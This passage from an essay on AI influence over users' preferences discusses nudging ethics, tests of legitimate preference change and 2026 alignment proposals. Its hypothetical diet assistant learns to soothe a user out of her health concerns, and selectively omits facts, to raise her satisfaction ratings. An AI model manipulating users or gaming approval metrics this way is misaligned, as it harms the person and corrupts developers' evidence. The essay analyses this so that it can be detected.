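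One way around unstable judgments is to ask what a fully informed and unbiased person would say, as with the privileged reward described earlier. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets Thaler and Sunstein's standard this way, but notes that applying it requires deciding which ways of thinking are irrational. If Alice cares much less about her health in 20 years than about tonight's dinner, some theorists will call that a bias to remove and others her preference. Sugden quotes *Nudge* as promising to use people's own preferences, "not those of some bureaucrat", but whoever decides which ways of thinking are irrational has some of the bureaucrat's power.

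### Asking before and after

Perhaps a system should need approval from the person both before and after its influence. Pettigrew shows why this isn't enough, using a government that nudges people to adopt children. The numbers show how much two people value each life:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
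| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The happy parent approves of the nudge afterward, but only because adopting changed their values. Asking beforehand would have shown that they didn't want it. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after, so the nudge passes both checks. But they now value their life at 12, when they could have kept a life they valued at 120.

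Pettigrew's solution is to use the weighted average of different selves' values mentioned earlier. If the earlier self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99$$

to the unhappy parent. This is less than 120, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, the same calculation gives 38, which is more than 12, so this nudge passes. Pettigrew had first described it as seemingly illegitimate, but with these numbers it passes the check beforehand whenever the later self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight.

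The average can still reward a system for changing people more thoroughly. Suppose Alice at first values healthy eating at 10 and fast food at 2, and would keep those values without the assistant's soothing. With the same weights, fast food is worth 6.5 if the assistant raises her later rating of it to 20, and 11.5 if it raises that rating to 40. The first attempt fails and the second passes, though the only difference is that the assistant soothed her more effectively.

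Alice could prevent this by giving very little weight to a later self she wouldn't recognize. Pettigrew allows this, but points out that many people have never decided how much weight their other selves should get. If Alice hasn't, a developer would have to guess, or ask her after the assistant has already influenced her.

### How the preference formed

If satisfaction with the outcome can't distinguish Alice from the pupil, the process that produced it might. The table gives four process criteria and a way to check each one:

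| Criterion | Possible check | Alice | The pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Correct false beliefs, then ask again | Fails if she is content only because she thinks fast food won't affect her condition | Probably passes, since the new taste depends little on disputed facts |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Change something that should matter | Fails if a worrying blood test makes no difference although she still cares about her health | Fails if they love a clumsy recording simply because the teacher praised it |
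| Consent | Compare the influence with what the person agreed to beforehand | Fails, since she asked for help eating well | Passes if the course taught what it advertised |
| Ability to turn back | Offer an easy way to undo the change | Passes if the assistant will help her eat well again when she asks | Passes if they can leave the course and listen to other music |

Each check can detect some kinds of bad influence but misses others. For example, the assistant could tell Alice only true things, such as that one burger does little harm, and leave out what happens if she eats one every day. Correcting her false beliefs would then not change her preference, so developers would also have to ask what she hadn't heard.

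Responsiveness to reasons is hard to judge without knowing what the person cares about. If the assistant has made Alice care less about living a long life, she may understand her blood test perfectly and still order a burger. Anyone who calls this a failure to respond to reasons is assuming that her health should matter to her more than it does.

People can't always give fully informed consent beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that change a person's core preferences and teach them something they couldn't have learned any other way. Coming to love music may be such an experience. The pupil couldn't have known what the new taste would be like, but could agree to the lessons. Alice could likewise agree to encouragement or firm refusals without knowing how she would later feel about food. If the developers ask for her consent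 only after the assistant has soothed her, the assistant may have helped produce her answer.

Being able to reverse a change protects people who want to reverse it. But if Alice never asks for healthy meals again, that doesn't show that her new preference is sound. The assistant may have removed her reason to ask, or she may be leaving things as they are, as many people do with default settings.

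### Telling people about the influence

Developers could tell Alice what the assistant did and then ask whether she still approves. Pettigrew notes that being glad about a choice is different from being glad that someone nudged you into it. A person who wants to run their own life might welcome the result and still object to the nudge.

An independent interviewer could show Alice her original request and explain that the assistant had learned to calm her because this raised her satisfaction. They could also give her a less reassuring account of her diet, like the website that made Thomas reconsider. If she had thought the assistant was giving impartial health advice, she might withdraw her approval. The pupil would probably not mind learning that the teacher began with the most tuneful pieces to win the class over.

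The validation becomes circular again if the assistant has changed what Alice values. She may say that she used to worry too much and is grateful for the help, but her approval after disclosure then comes from the same change that the developers are trying to judge. Her approval would be even less informative if the assistant wrote the disclosure, since the assistant could describe the soothing as kindness.

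Disapproval isn't conclusive either. Pettigrew points out that people who learn about a nudge may resist it to avoid feeling like a dupe, and a pupil could react this way to a good teacher. Developers could estimate how common this reaction is by telling other users about influence that nearly everyone considers harmless. If half of them also objected, Alice's objection would be weaker evidence.

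### Asking again after time away

Developers could also pause the assistant for a few months before asking Alice again. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's influence can fade with time, so a break may help. If Alice's old worries return during the break, her contentment probably depended on regular reassurance. If the pupil still listens to quartets long after the course has ended, the taste no longer depends on the teacher's presence.

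But a preference can last without being good for the person. Alice might keep her new eating habits, or go on believing something false that the assistant told her. Influence can outlast the system that caused it, as in the X experiment, so thorough manipulation could pass this test of persistence more easily than mild manipulation.

Good influence can also fade. A pupil may lose interest in music when a weekly class ends and still be right to value the class. A break from the system tests how much a preference depends on continued contact, but developers need other evidence to decide whether that dependence is a problem.

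The tests are more useful together. Suppose an independent interviewer corrects Alice's factual mistakes, waits three months with the assistant off, tells her what the assistant did and asks whether she approves. A "yes" would be much harder to attribute to false beliefs, a passing mood or misplaced trust, but it could still come from values the assistant gave her.

### Governing how preferences form

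Two proposals from 2026 would make changes in preferences part of alignment itself. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a system should try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They propose five such limits, which have different effects on Alice's assistant:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Kanwal and Tran want everyday choices to support deeper commitments. But their formula measures only how much the layers disagree, and soothing Alice out of caring about her health ends the disagreement too.
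- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much the person regrets what happened, judged by their preferences at the end. Alice has no regrets, so the assistant passes. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could require endorsement over a longer period instead.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast preferences may move away from a baseline. It could catch a large change like Alice's.
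- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to increase expected factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. It would stop the assistant from lying about fast food, but it doesn't cover disagreements about values.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. The assistant would have to keep healthy eating easy for Alice to return to.

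The bounded-influence rule shows how much depends on the developers' choices. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at step $t$ between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline, the rule requires

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}$$

where $B$ is the total influence allowed and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit for each step. Suppose an app replaces the music teacher, and the pupil's liking for quartets rises from 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale. If the baseline is no lessons and the liking would have stayed at 2, the final gap is 6. If the baseline is a human tutor who would have had the same effect, the gap is zero. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education, so the same app could break the rule or follow it perfectly, depending on the comparison.

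The other proposal concerns whole societies. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal AI assistant while the norms around them change. A person's values $V$ and the assistant's model of those values $M$ develop as follows:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + \dots \qquad M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

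Here $E$ is the set of values that best fits current social conditions, $w$ is how quickly people learn from those conditions, $\alpha$ is the assistant's influence, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its model. The dots stand for the influence of friends and small random changes.

Because $M$ is based on the past, the assistant holds people back. If $E$ moves by $v$ at each step and we ignore the terms in the dots, people's values eventually trail it by

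$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, the lag is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the lag is 0.5, five times as large. Tomašev and colleagues therefore warn that assistants that don't adapt could lock people into outdated values.

In this model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not their views or the assistant's fit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap". A company that treated heavy use as proof of good alignment would be reasoning in a circle, because the assistant's agreement with its users helped produce that use.

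An assistant that updates faster would reduce the lag, but the model assumes that the values in $E$ are the best ones to have. The fox who stops wanting unreachable grapes has adapted well to its conditions. Similarly, if everyone around Alice stopped worrying about their diet, soothing her could count as helping her keep up. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting a change in society can be morally necessary. But a developer who built an assistant to follow social norms would have to decide which norms it should follow and whether people should be free to resist them.

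Constructive Alignment also gives developers authority over what people should want. They would choose the baseline, the limits and the estimate of well-being, which includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran add that when someone's current path involves harms such as addiction or violence, a no-intervention baseline isn't enough and the system may need to intervene. Many people would accept this for addiction, but someone has to decide which other harms justify intervention. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these are value judgments and want developers to state them openly so that others can challenge them.

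Users could set some of the limits themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people say which changes in their preferences they would accept, though their model can't yet express this. Alice came close to doing so when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. If the developers had stored that instruction and checked the assistant against it, they would have been using her standard instead of their own. But if her doctor later told her that she had recovered and could eat what she liked, she would have a good reason to drop the rule. The developers couldn't tell from the stored instruction whether she had dropped it because of the doctor's news or the assistant's soothing.
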